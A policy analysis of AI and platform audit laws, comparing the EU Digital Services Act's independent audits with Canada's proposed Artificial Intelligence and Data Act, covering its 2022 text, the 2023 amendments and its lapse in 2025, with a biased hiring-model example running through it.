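The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Many of them use AI to recommend posts, target advertisements and remove illegal content. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The vendor of the ranking model, which doesn't have that many users, would have no duties under these rules.

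Article 37 requires each of these companies to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover far more than New York's. Auditors assess whether the company has met many duties, including identifying and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, offering recommendations not based on profiling, and reporting accurately on content moderation. They also check whether the company follows any voluntary codes of conduct it has joined. The European Commission's detailed rules for the audits give auditors a special role in assessing compliance early on.

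Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains how these rules work. For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. If the evidence does not allow a conclusion, the auditor must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A company that receives a less than positive opinion has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify doing something else.

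KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Negative conclusions on individual obligations nearly halved, but the share of negative overall opinions hardly changed, because a platform that fails one obligation gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty. The overall opinion is therefore of little use for comparing companies. The percentages for obligations also exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion, and some platforms had many of these. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has some interest in presenting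 the system as a success.

In the first round, according to Zornetta, auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms. In the second round, the hardest duty for platforms to meet was telling people promptly what had been decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this duty.

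Most of the 2026 reports are now out. Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat a year earlier, but it now appears throughout their risk assessments, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Google, for instance, added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports measure companies against the risks named in the DSA and do not establish whether users are safe.

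### The auditors' criteria and independence

The DSA uses many terms that need interpretation, such as when it requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to work out what such terms require. Instead, the accounting firm EY mostly copied the text of the law into its Facebook report as the criterion, and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook's threshold for "frequently" started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY therefore judged Facebook partly by Facebook's own definitions, a weakness that Benbouzid and colleagues saw in audits of machine learning.

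During the consultation on the detailed rules, major audit firms had warned that leaving them to set the criteria would make reports hard to compare and could undermine their independence. Holznagel replies that the law is the criterion and that auditors have to interpret it, even if they sometimes disagree, as courts do.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditors took this to mean users' stated age, which a child can easily falsify. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. On the separate duty to let users change how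 a platform recommends content, TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked the evidence to assess every change to the system over the year.

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors passed claims with less support. Four reports are a small sample, and Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. Still, a client should not fare worse because its auditor is frank about the evidence. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users, such as accounts that behave like children, and record which advertisements they receive.

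The audits also had larger gaps. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, including those on systemic risk and the protection of minors, because the Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel found nothing in the DSA that permits an auditor to withhold a conclusion for this reason. In its YouTube report, EY also declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. This is a serious omission for platforms whose main risks come from what their algorithms recommend.

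Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, and the DSA tries to limit the effect of this on the auditor's independence. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, may not take a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But few firms qualify. EY conducted nine of the first 19 audits, Deloitte four and KPMG three, and Zornetta notes that many of these firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

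It is hard to tell from the reports whether being paid by the companies they audited made auditors lenient. X chose and paid FTI Consulting, whose audit was rather critical. FTI assessed X's handling of systemic risk despite an open investigation, and reported seeing no evidence of robust risk assessments. But it also concluded that X gave researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X in preliminary findings of failing to do so.

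### Faults of auditing and faults of the laws

Supporters of compulsory audits can blame these disappointing results on narrow definitions and weak enforcement rather than on auditing itself. New York's experience largely supports this view. Employers could read the law's definitions as excluding them, and the agency missed most of what a second review of the same documents found. The audits that did take place revealed low ratios by race that employers might otherwise not have disclosed. If employers had to declare whether they used a covered tool, their silence would no longer be ambiguous. But better enforcement of the present rules would not supply the missing data on race, or stop an auditor from measuring at the median when recruiters read only the top of the list.

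The reply is less convincing for the EU. A platform with 45 million users can hardly argue that the law does not apply to it, and the Commission does enforce the law. By KPMG's count at the start of 2026, the Commission had opened 15 investigations, one of which had ended in a fine and two in binding commitments. It has since fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million. Yet the auditors adopted their clients' definitions and cited the Commission's investigations as a reason to examine less. More enforcement of the same kind would not fix this, but the Commission could forbid auditors to skip obligations under investigation, and it could also define more of the law's vague terms itself.

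It has begun to do the latter. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with them. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, again FTI, rejected the argument and in 2026 rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. FTI cannot compel Pornhub to change, but the Commission can order it to and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

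## Canada's AI bill as tabled in 2022

Canada's proposed AIDA would have covered commercial AI in general, not only hiring tools or very large platforms. It would have imposed duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems, and let a minister order an audit of a company that seemed to neglect those duties.

### An AI law inside a privacy bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Most of the bill was about privacy. It revived Bill C-11, a reform of private-sector privacy law that had died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021 (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*). The new bill contained a revised privacy act, an act to create a privacy tribunal, and AIDA, which was Part 3 and had no counterpart in C-11.

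The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022) complained that AIDA came as a surprise. The 2021 budget and the minister's mandate letter had mentioned a new Data Commissioner, but neither had described the rules that the commissioner would help enforce.

The first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada defines an AI system broadly, as one that uses machine learning or another technique to process data about human activities and generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The applicant-ranking model easily fits this definition. However, AIDA's main duties covered only activities in the course of international or interprovincial trade, because Canada's provinces regulate most business within their own borders.

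The bill did not apply to federal government institutions, so a federal department could have used AI to rank its own job applicants without any duty under AIDA. It also excluded products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies, and the cabinet could exempt other federal and provincial bodies by regulation. An opposition member called this "the ultimate loophole" during the second-reading debate (openparliament.ca, 2022).

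In the private sector, a company was "responsible" for a system if it designed, developed or managed the system or made it available for use. Both the vendor of the ranking model and the employers who run it could therefore have had duties, whereas New York places duties only on the employer.

### The duties in sections 6 to 12

- Section 6: a company that used anonymised data for an AI system had to set up measures for how it anonymised, used and managed the data. This applied whether or not the system was high-impact.
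- Section 7: a company responsible for any AI system had to assess whether the system was high-impact.
- Section 8: if it was, the company had to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or "biased output".
- Section 9: the company had to monitor whether it complied with its mitigation measures and whether they worked.
- Section 10: it had to keep records that described these measures in general terms and gave the reasons for its assessment under section 7.
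- Section 11: anyone who supplied or operated a high-impact system had to publish a plain-language description of its use, its outputs and the mitigation measures.
- Section 12: a company responsible for a high-impact system had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

Section 7 left the classification to the company, as New York's law does. Unlike that law, AIDA would have required the company to write down its reasons, and section 13 would have let the minister demand them without suspecting any wrongdoing.

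AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or economic loss. It defined biased output as output that "adversely differentiates" against someone, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act or a combination of those grounds. The grounds include age and disability, which New York's audits omit. AIDA did not count output as biased if it was meant to reduce a group's disadvantage and did so.

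All seven duties were process requirements. The bill required a company to have measures against bias and to check that they worked, but it did not prohibit the company from selling a model with biased output.

### An audit on suspicion

Under section 15 of AIDA, the minister could order an audit only with "reasonable grounds to believe" that a company had contravened sections 6 to 12 or had disobeyed an order to hand over records. The bill did not require regular audits. The minister could require the company to conduct the audit itself or to hire an independent auditor. In both cases, the company had to pay for the audit and send the minister the report. Whoever conducted the audit needed qualifications that regulations would specify.

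A company that aroused no suspicion might therefore never be audited. The bill also did not require anyone to check a system before it was sold. One committee member, quoted by openparliament.ca, contrasted the original text, which had no conformity assessment, with the government's later proposal, which included tasks to complete before release.

To order an audit, the minister needed grounds to believe that the vendor had breached a duty, for instance by never monitoring its mitigation measures. Suppose a journalist shows that the ranking model places women below equally qualified men. Under section 14, the minister could then demand the vendor's more detailed records, because the finding would be a reason to believe that the model could produce biased output. The finding might also suggest a breach, but biased output was not in itself a breach. A vendor with a full set of documented measures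 could reply that it had complied and that the measures had not worked well enough.

Tech Policy Press' *How to Fix Canada's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* objects that the company under scrutiny would select and pay its auditor, and cites the work of Raji and colleagues on the poor quality of such audits. The article also treats the choice between an internal and an independent audit as the company's. The wording of section 15 suggests that the minister would make that choice, because the minister's order would require one or the other. But the section did not provide for the minister to name the auditor, and a minister who ordered an internal audit would be relying on the company already under suspicion.

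The government described this power as stricter than it was. The *Bill C-27 summary* from the minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), lists "ordering third-party audits" among the tasks of a new AI and Data Commissioner, who would assist the minister. It does not mention that a first-party audit would also satisfy section 15. The privacy part of the same bill was firmer, because it let the Privacy Commissioner audit a company's handling of personal information directly, also on reasonable grounds, even if a breach was only likely in the future.

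After an AIDA audit, the minister could order the company to fix anything raised in the report and to publish information about the audit, except confidential business information. Without an order to publish, job applicants would have had no way to learn what the auditor found. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it, with or without an audit. The minister could file these orders in the Federal Court to make them enforceable as orders of that court.

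### Penalties

The bill had two levels of offence. The table shows the maximum fines for companies at each level, in Canadian dollars. Each maximum is the fixed sum or the share of the company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater.

| Offence | Prosecution by indictment (the more serious procedure) | Summary prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an independent auditor | $10 million or 3% | $5 million or 2% |
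| One of three general offences | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% |

The first general offence was building or using an AI system with personal information that one knew or believed came from a crime. The second was releasing a system that caused serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, while knowing that such harm or damage was likely or being reckless about whether it was. The third was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if that loss occurred. Individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day for these offences, but could only be fined for those in the first row of the table.

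A vendor would have committed the first general offence if it knowingly trained its model on stolen résumés. If the model only ranked women too low, the vendor would probably have committed none of the three general offences. It could then have been fined only for neglecting its duties under sections 6 to 12, and it would have had a defence if it could show due diligence.

The bill also allowed for administrative monetary penalties, which do not require a criminal trial. It did not specify their size or which breaches they would apply to.

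### What the bill left to regulations

Most of the duties applied "in accordance with the regulations", which did not yet exist. The cabinet would make the most important regulations and the minister some of the others. Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found the bill hard to understand fully without them. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa notes that the bill postponed even the definition of the high-impact systems to which its main duties applied.

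A vendor that read the bill in 2022 to find out what it would have to do could have learned the following.

| The vendor's question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Does AIDA apply to us? | Yes, if the vendor sells to employers in other provinces or countries. |
| Does it apply to a customer that hires only in its own province? | Unclear. The customer manages the system, but perhaps not in the course of interprovincial trade. |
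| Is the model high-impact? | No answer. The cabinet would set the criteria. |
| How do we carry out that assessment? | No answer. The cabinet could specify this. |
| Which tests for bias must we run, and how often? | No answer. The cabinet could specify the measures. |
| Women reach the top fifth of the list 0.6 times as often as men. Is that acceptable? | No answer. It depends on whether the difference has a justification, which the cabinet could define. |
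| What must our records contain? | The measures in general terms and the reasons for the classification. The minister could require more. |
| Must we report that a qualified applicant lost an interview? | Only if this is "material harm", which the cabinet could define. |
| Who may audit us? | A person with the right qualifications, which the cabinet would set. |

The cabinet would also choose when each provision took effect, so it could wait for the regulations and the vendor would not have to guess at the rules under threat of a fine. But members of Parliament had to vote on the bill without knowing what the regulations would require.

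The bill's privacy part would have required companies to explain, on request, any automated prediction that had a significant impact on someone, including the main factors and the source of the personal information. This would have helped some job applicants, but Charland and colleagues describe the privacy act as covering applicants at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and telecommunications companies, and most employers are not federally regulated.

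### The dispute over a framework law

Critics called AIDA a shell. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2023) asked whether Parliament would accept a new income tax act that let the revenue minister decide later who pays tax, what counts as income and which deductions to allow. He thought AIDA left similar questions open, including which systems and harms the law would cover and how to balance safety against rights such as freedom of expression, and he wanted elected legislators to settle them. Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* reports that he later told Parliament the bill set a dangerous precedent and asked whether quantum computing would be next for "fiat by regulation".

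Some of the businesses that stood to gain from light rules also disliked the arrangement. Startup and corporate executives said it created uncertainty that could stifle innovation, according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*.

The government replied in March 2023 with a companion document, available in full as AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. In it, the government argued that regulations could identify more precisely than a statute which systems needed rules, match foreign laws such as the EU's, and change as the technology did. It also said Canada needed the law because, although human rights commissions can help victims of discrimination, people may never find out that an AI system treated them unfairly. One of its examples was a large company's résumé-screening system that discriminated against women.

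The document listed seven factors that the government would consider in deciding what was high-impact:

- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights, including from unintended uses
- how severe the harm could be
- the scale of use
- harm that had already happened
- how far people could reasonably opt out
- imbalances of economic or social circumstances, or the age of the people affected
- how well another law already dealt with the risk

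Most of these factors favour including the ranking model. Similar products had already discriminated, applicants can hardly opt out of a system they do not know about, and an employer has more power than someone looking for work. The last factor could count against inclusion, since human rights law already prohibits discrimination in hiring. But the document also listed employment screening systems among four kinds of system that interested the government, so the vendor could be fairly confident that the model would be included.

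The vendor could also learn roughly how the work would be divided. In the document's example, a firm that develops and sells a high-impact system has to test it and give buyers documentation. The firm that buys and runs the system has to check that its own use is appropriate, monitor the system and publish a description. The buyer is liable for harm the system causes only if it failed in its own duties. On bias, the document explained that a difference between groups could be justified if it came from a factor relevant to the decision, such as income in a credit decision. Work experience might be such a factor for the ranking model. This guidance did not set an acceptable impact ratio or require a particular test.

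The timetable allowed two years between royal assent, the last step in passing a Canadian law, and the first binding rules:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Consultation on what the regulations should contain | 6 |
| Drafting | 12 |
| Consultation on the draft | 3 |
| Bringing the first regulations into force | 3 |

AIDA would therefore have taken effect no earlier than 2025, and the government planned to focus on education and voluntary compliance for the first few years.

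Sookman was unpersuaded by the document because it had no legal force, so a later minister could ignore its factors. Companies could also learn little from its promises of "appropriate" measures about what they would have to do. Consultation after the vote could improve the regulations but not change the structure of the law.

The government had the better argument on technical detail, because methods for testing AI change quickly and a statute that prescribed one could soon be out of date. There was also a case for some flexibility about scope. ChatGPT appeared five months after Champagne tabled the bill, and a fixed list of high-impact uses from June 2022 might well have left out general-purpose chatbots. But Parliament could have kept that flexibility without leaving the definition empty, by listing the first high-impact uses in the Act, including employment, and letting the cabinet add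 to the list. As Sookman pointed out, the EU's proposal already defined categories of high-risk systems.

The House of Commons nevertheless approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* records two votes that day, of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The bill still did not define "high-impact system". Later that year Champagne offered to define the term by listing classes of system, including hiring tools.

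## The amended Canadian bill and its end, 2023 to 2025

The House of Commons industry committee began studying Bill C-27 on 26 September 2023. Champagne appeared that day and outlined changes to AIDA, and two days later the committee demanded the drafts. He sent the full text on 28 November, with a guide explaining the department's reasons (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Businesses and members of Parliament had asked most consistently for more clarity. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a marked-up version of AIDA, shows that the amendments replaced all the duties in sections 6 to 12.

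### Seven classes of high-impact use

The 2022 bill had left the cabinet to define "high-impact system". Under the amendments, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. There were seven classes:

1. Employment: decisions about recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, training, transfer or dismissal.
2. Services: decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, of what type, at what cost and with what priority.
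3. Biometrics: using data about the body to identify people, except to confirm their identity with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Online content: moderating or prioritising what people see on platforms such as search engines and social media.
5. Health care and emergency services, except for medical devices.
6. Courts and administrative bodies: decisions about a person who is a party to a case.
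7. Policing: helping officers to carry out their duties.

The applicant-ranking model belongs in the first class. The guide lists "how to rank applicants" among the decisions in which AI can repeat past discrimination.

The government included the first two classes to extend the protections of the Canadian Human Rights Act to AI, and online content because of its cumulative effect on society. It left out medical devices because Health Canada already assesses them before sale. AIDA still did not bind government institutions, but the last two classes would have covered the private companies that sell AI to courts and police.

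The cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation. It would have to consider how severe and widespread the adverse impacts might be, who would suffer them, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. *Bill C-27*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, pointed out that the government admitted some overlap between its first seven classes and existing laws, which made it hard to predict when that last factor would keep a use off the list.

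### Model makers, sellers and operators

In the 2022 bill, anyone "responsible" for a high-impact system had much the same duties. Developers objected that they might be held accountable for what happened after they sold a product. The amendments separated three roles, although one company could hold more than one.

| Role | Main duties | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Making a machine learning model available for use in a high-impact system (section 9) | Measures for the training data and the risk of biased output; a model card | A company that supplies the vendor with a model for reading résumés |
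| Making a high-impact system available (section 10) | Impact assessment; mitigation measures and tests of them; features for human oversight; reliability and robustness; an operating manual | The vendor |
| Managing the system's operations (section 11) | Further mitigation measures and tests; human oversight; a channel for feedback; a public description; a response to serious harm | The employer |

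A model card describes a machine learning model for those who will build on it, and usually covers its intended uses and known limits. AIDA left it to regulations to specify what the card had to contain. A vendor that trained its own model and sold it only inside its own software would still have needed a card, because section 10 extended the model maker's duties to any model within a high-impact system.

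All these duties would have begun when a company put a model or system on the market or into use in international or interprovincial trade. Research and development alone would not have triggered them.

### Tests without a pass mark

Section 10 set out what the vendor had to do before it first released the ranking model. It had to assess the adverse impacts of the intended use and of any other use it could reasonably foresee, such as an employer using the scores to set starting salaries. It then had to establish measures against the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether they worked.

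Suppose the vendor removes names and gendered words from résumés before the model scores them, then tests the change and finds that the impact ratio for women rises from 0.6 to 0.65. The vendor has carried out the test that section 10 required. The section did not name a metric, prescribe a method or set a minimum result, so the small improvement would not in itself have prevented a release.

One paragraph did require a result, which was that the system be "performing reliably and as intended" and be robust, meaning that it would continue to do so in adverse or unusual circumstances. For the ranking model, such a circumstance might be a résumé in an odd format or one with hidden text meant to raise its score. But this paragraph set no threshold either. A model built to predict whom recruiters would invite would also be working "as intended" even if it copied their preference for men.

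Regulations could have filled the gap, because the cabinet could have prescribed further measures for companies to take before release and set different rules for different categories of system. It could, for example, have set a minimum impact ratio for hiring tools. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expected the rules for policing and health care to differ, and wrote that a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal mitigation. But the department did not commit to any numerical limit.

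The amendments dealt better with products that change. If a change could create different risks or weaken the mitigation measures, the altered system counted as a new one. A vendor that retrained the ranking model on another year of applications might therefore have had to repeat the assessment and tests before releasing the new version.

### What the employer had to do

The employer had to establish and test its own mitigation measures and have people oversee the system. The employer did not have to repeat the vendor's work unless it had reasonable grounds to believe the vendor had left something undone.

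It also had to publish a plain-language description of how it used the system, what output the system produced and the mitigation measures. An applicant could have learned from the employer's website that software ranked applications. Unlike New York's law, AIDA did not require the employer to tell applicants individually. The new section 6 required a notice only where someone might mistake an AI system for a person, which could happen with a chatbot that conducts interviews but not with a model that scores résumés in the background. The employer also had to let "users" comment on the system's performance, but the users of the ranking model are the recruiters, not the applicants.

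Section 11 had stricter rules for serious harm. An operator had to investigate if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that its system had caused such harm or that the mitigation measures could not prevent it. If the suspicion proved correct, the operator had to stop the system until it had better measures, report to the AI and Data Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner when the system resumed. The guide gave death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm and included near misses, in which only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

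A lost interview would hardly have met that standard. The 2022 bill had required both the vendor and the employer to report "material harm", an undefined term that might have covered more. Section 10 did not require the vendor to report, although a vendor that hears from many employers may be the first to notice a pattern. The amendments may therefore have weakened incident reporting for hiring tools, unless the vendor also ran the software for its customers and so counted as an operator.

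Section 12 also required both companies to have a written accountability framework that described staff roles and reporting lines, policies on risk and data, and staff training. An operator's framework also had to explain how staff should report serious harm or failed mitigation measures. Each company had to take account of its size and its system's risks, so small companies could have simpler frameworks. The government compared the framework to the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires.

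An accountability framework was mainly an internal document. Under section 13, the Commissioner could demand it without suspecting a breach and could recommend corrections, but the company did not have to accept them.

### An outside assessor for general-purpose systems

The amendments added separate rules for general-purpose systems, which companies design for many fields and purposes, including ones they did not foresee during development. One example is a chatbot that can write poems, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Before first releasing a general-purpose system, the developer would have had to take steps similar to those for a high-impact system. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the developer would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise the output as AI-generated, using free software if necessary.

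Section 7(1)(i) required a third party with qualifications set by regulation to assess whether the developer had complied with the other pre-release duties. High-impact systems faced no such routine check, so a vendor whose hiring tool influenced who got an interview could have relied on its own assessment, while the developer of a chatbot used mostly for drafting emails would have needed an outside assessor.

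In the guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada justified separate rules for general-purpose systems by their scale and wide range of uses. Those are reasons to examine such systems closely, but they do not explain why a system for hiring or policing should be exempt from outside assessment. A product could belong to both categories, so a general-purpose assistant intended for hiring among other tasks would have needed an outside assessor, while a narrower product that ranked applicants in the same way would not.

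In the assessment, the third party would have checked whether the developer had tested its mitigation measures, but not necessarily whether the results were good enough. Section 7 did not require the developer to publish the assessment or send it to the Commissioner, and it did not prevent the developer from choosing the assessor.

### The rewritten power to audit

Outside scrutiny of high-impact systems depended on section 15, which let the minister order audits. The amendments transferred this power to the Commissioner and let the Commissioner conduct audits directly. They also extended the grounds for an audit to include likely breaches as well as past ones.

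During a direct audit, the Commissioner could enter business premises, use the company's computers, copy data, remove items for examination and test the AI system. The Commissioner could also demand personal or confidential business information. The company would pay for an audit that it conducted or commissioned under an order, but the section did not require it to pay for an audit conducted by the Commissioner.

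This answered the earlier objection that a company under suspicion would choose and pay its own auditor. An official could now run pairs of résumés through the ranking model and record the scores, without relying on the vendor's account of its tests.

The 2022 bill would have let the minister demand the vendor's detailed records if a journalist exposed bias in the ranking model. The amendments removed that power, and the new section 14 concerned only how companies classified their systems and models. The Commissioner could instead start by demanding the vendor's accountability framework. If the framework showed that nobody was responsible for testing the mitigation measures, the Commissioner might have reasonable grounds for an audit, which might confirm an impact ratio of 0.6.

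The 2022 text had let the minister order a company to address anything in the audit report. Under the amendments, the minister could instead issue orders to bring the company into compliance or remedy a breach, including an order to withdraw the system if compliance was impossible. A low impact ratio was still not a breach in itself, so unless a regulation had set a limit, a vendor that had done the required assessment and tests could argue that there was nothing to remedy.

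### A regulator inside the industry ministry

The minister would still have chosen the Commissioner from among the industry department's senior officials. If the minister appointed nobody, the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because the department exists partly to help the AI industry grow.

In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) called the lack of an independent regulator perhaps the bill's most glaring shortcoming. This coalition of civil liberties groups, academics and the businessman Jim Balsillie wanted the Commissioner to be an officer of Parliament, like Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who could receive complaints from the public. Ana Brandusescu, a researcher at McGill University, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that agencies that both promote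 and regulate an industry are prone to capture by it, citing nuclear regulators as an example. Business groups often opposed the coalition's other demands, but the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) also wanted the Commissioner to be independent of the ministry.

The government replied that the Commissioner's office would be structurally separate from the department's other work and that the amendments would write its functions into law. The Commissioner would publish an annual report and could exchange information with other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The minister could request an audit, but the Commissioner would have to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one.

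That last rule would have given companies some protection from harassment by a minister, but it would have done less to stop a minister who wanted to prevent an audit. The amendments gave the Commissioner no fixed term and no protection against removal, and the minister would decide whether to order a remedy after the audit. The critics were right that these changes had not made the regulator independent.

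### Who was consulted

Champagne often pointed to some 300 consultations on the bill. A committee member went through the list he had supplied and counted 216 with businesses, mostly large ones, and 28 with academics. By that count, about 72% were with businesses. The consultations took place after he had tabled the bill, when its basic structure was already set.

Unions and other labour organisations had good reason to expect a larger role, since employment was the first class of high-impact use. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), the Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to rethink the law around human, labour and privacy rights. The Assembly of First Nations objected that Canada had not consulted First Nations as nations and warned that a lawsuit was likely. Balsillie and colleagues added that neither the bill nor the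 amendments mentioned Indigenous peoples' right to control data about themselves.

In his letter to the committee, Champagne presented the amendments as proof that the government had listened. They did replace the empty definition of high-impact systems and separate the duties of developers and operators. The amendments made the bill clearer but did not meet the main demands of civil society groups.

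Bianca Wylie, who works on digital governance in the public interest, told the committee to strike AIDA from the bill. She thought that consultation should involve people in workplaces that use AI, such as factories and dentists' offices, because the risks of AI depend on the setting. Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company, wanted Parliament to pass the law with further amendments. He said that collecting, labelling and preparing data made up 80% of the work in AI, and wanted companies to disclose how they treated the people who did it.

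### Harm to groups

AIDA defined harm as something that happens to an individual. Balsillie and colleagues proposed that the definition also cover harm to identifiable groups, collectively owned property and fundamental rights. They also wanted the Act to address risks to democracy and the environment.

The amendments partly addressed harm to groups. The cabinet would have to consider effects on the economy and society when it revised the list of high-impact uses. Section 10 also required the vendor to assess "adverse impacts", a phrase that could include effects on a group. But the vendor had to mitigate only the risks of harm to individuals and of biased output. If the ranking model slightly lowered the scores of everyone from a poor district, the vendor might have recorded this in its assessment and done nothing about it. Few of these applicants could show that the model had kept them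 from getting a job. A person's home district is also not a ground of discrimination under the Canadian Human Rights Act, though it may overlap with one, such as race.

The government's choice of classes made this gap more noticeable. It listed online content because of the effect on society as a whole, but did not mention harm to society in the duties that followed.

### Business objections

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce thought the classes were far too broad and complained that they had no minimum level of harm. The services class could cover home maintenance and entertainment. The Chamber also said that no other country treated content moderation as high-impact and that AIDA's classes as a whole were broader than the EU's high-risk categories. An industry witness quoted by openparliament.ca called the compliance costs "incredibly high" and said that large companies could meet them but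 might not launch some products in Canada.

The government answered that the duties would vary with the risk. This was only partly reassuring, because even a low-risk system in one of the classes needed an assessment, tests, records and a manual. The Chamber also noted that the guide had no legal force and would not limit later regulations.

On employment, however, the Chamber's solution would have removed much of the protection. It wanted the class to cover only AI systems whose decisions no human reviews, and to exclude those that make recommendations a person accepts or rejects. The vendor of the ranking model could then have argued that the model fell outside the class because recruiters make the final choice, even if they seldom read to the bottom of the list. New York's narrow definition has given employers a similar way to avoid coverage.

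The Chamber also objected to the Commissioner's audit powers. It argued that remote access to company computers could expose user data and source code, and that other governments might copy the power for worse purposes. The amendments allowed the Commissioner to enter a non-public system remotely only with the knowledge of its owner or the person in charge, and only for as long as the audit required. They did not exclude user data or source code, so the Chamber's request for such limits was reasonable. But its alternative, removing remote access altogether, would have made online systems harder to audit.

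It also called for limiting criminal liability to intentional and egregious uses that caused physical harm or serious fraud, and for two years to prepare once the government had written most of the regulations.

### Stuck at clause 2

AIDA was in clause 39 of Bill C-27, after the privacy reforms. In June 2023, Conservative members moved to divide the bill into three so that Parliament could study and vote on each part separately. The Liberals opposed this as a delaying tactic, according to openparliament.ca, and the bill was not divided.

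The committee began its clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024 and paused on 29 May. By November it had considered only 11 amendments to the whole bill, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024). The main obstacle was the proposed tribunal for privacy cases. The Conservatives wanted to give its powers to the Privacy Commissioner because they thought the tribunal would add bureaucracy.

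*Evidence Number 136* (2024), from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, records that on 26 September the members were still on clause 2, which contained the privacy act. After a short discussion of the tribunal, they moved on to a motion about subsidies for electric vehicle plants and sent the government's expert witnesses home.

During the rest of the meeting, members argued about who was to blame for the delay. Champagne had told reporters that the opposition parties had done everything possible for over a year to slow the bill. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party replied that the government side had been delaying, while the Liberal Ryan Turnbull denied that his questions to officials were a filibuster. Masse, who wanted to save the privacy reforms, doubted that the committee could reach the AI part in time for the bill to pass the Senate, even if Parliament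 sat for its full term, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

In November the committee postponed its work on the bill until at least February 2025, and it never resumed that work. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament on 6 January 2025, ending the session and Bill C-27 with it. The committee had not voted on any of the AIDA amendments.

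### Why it failed

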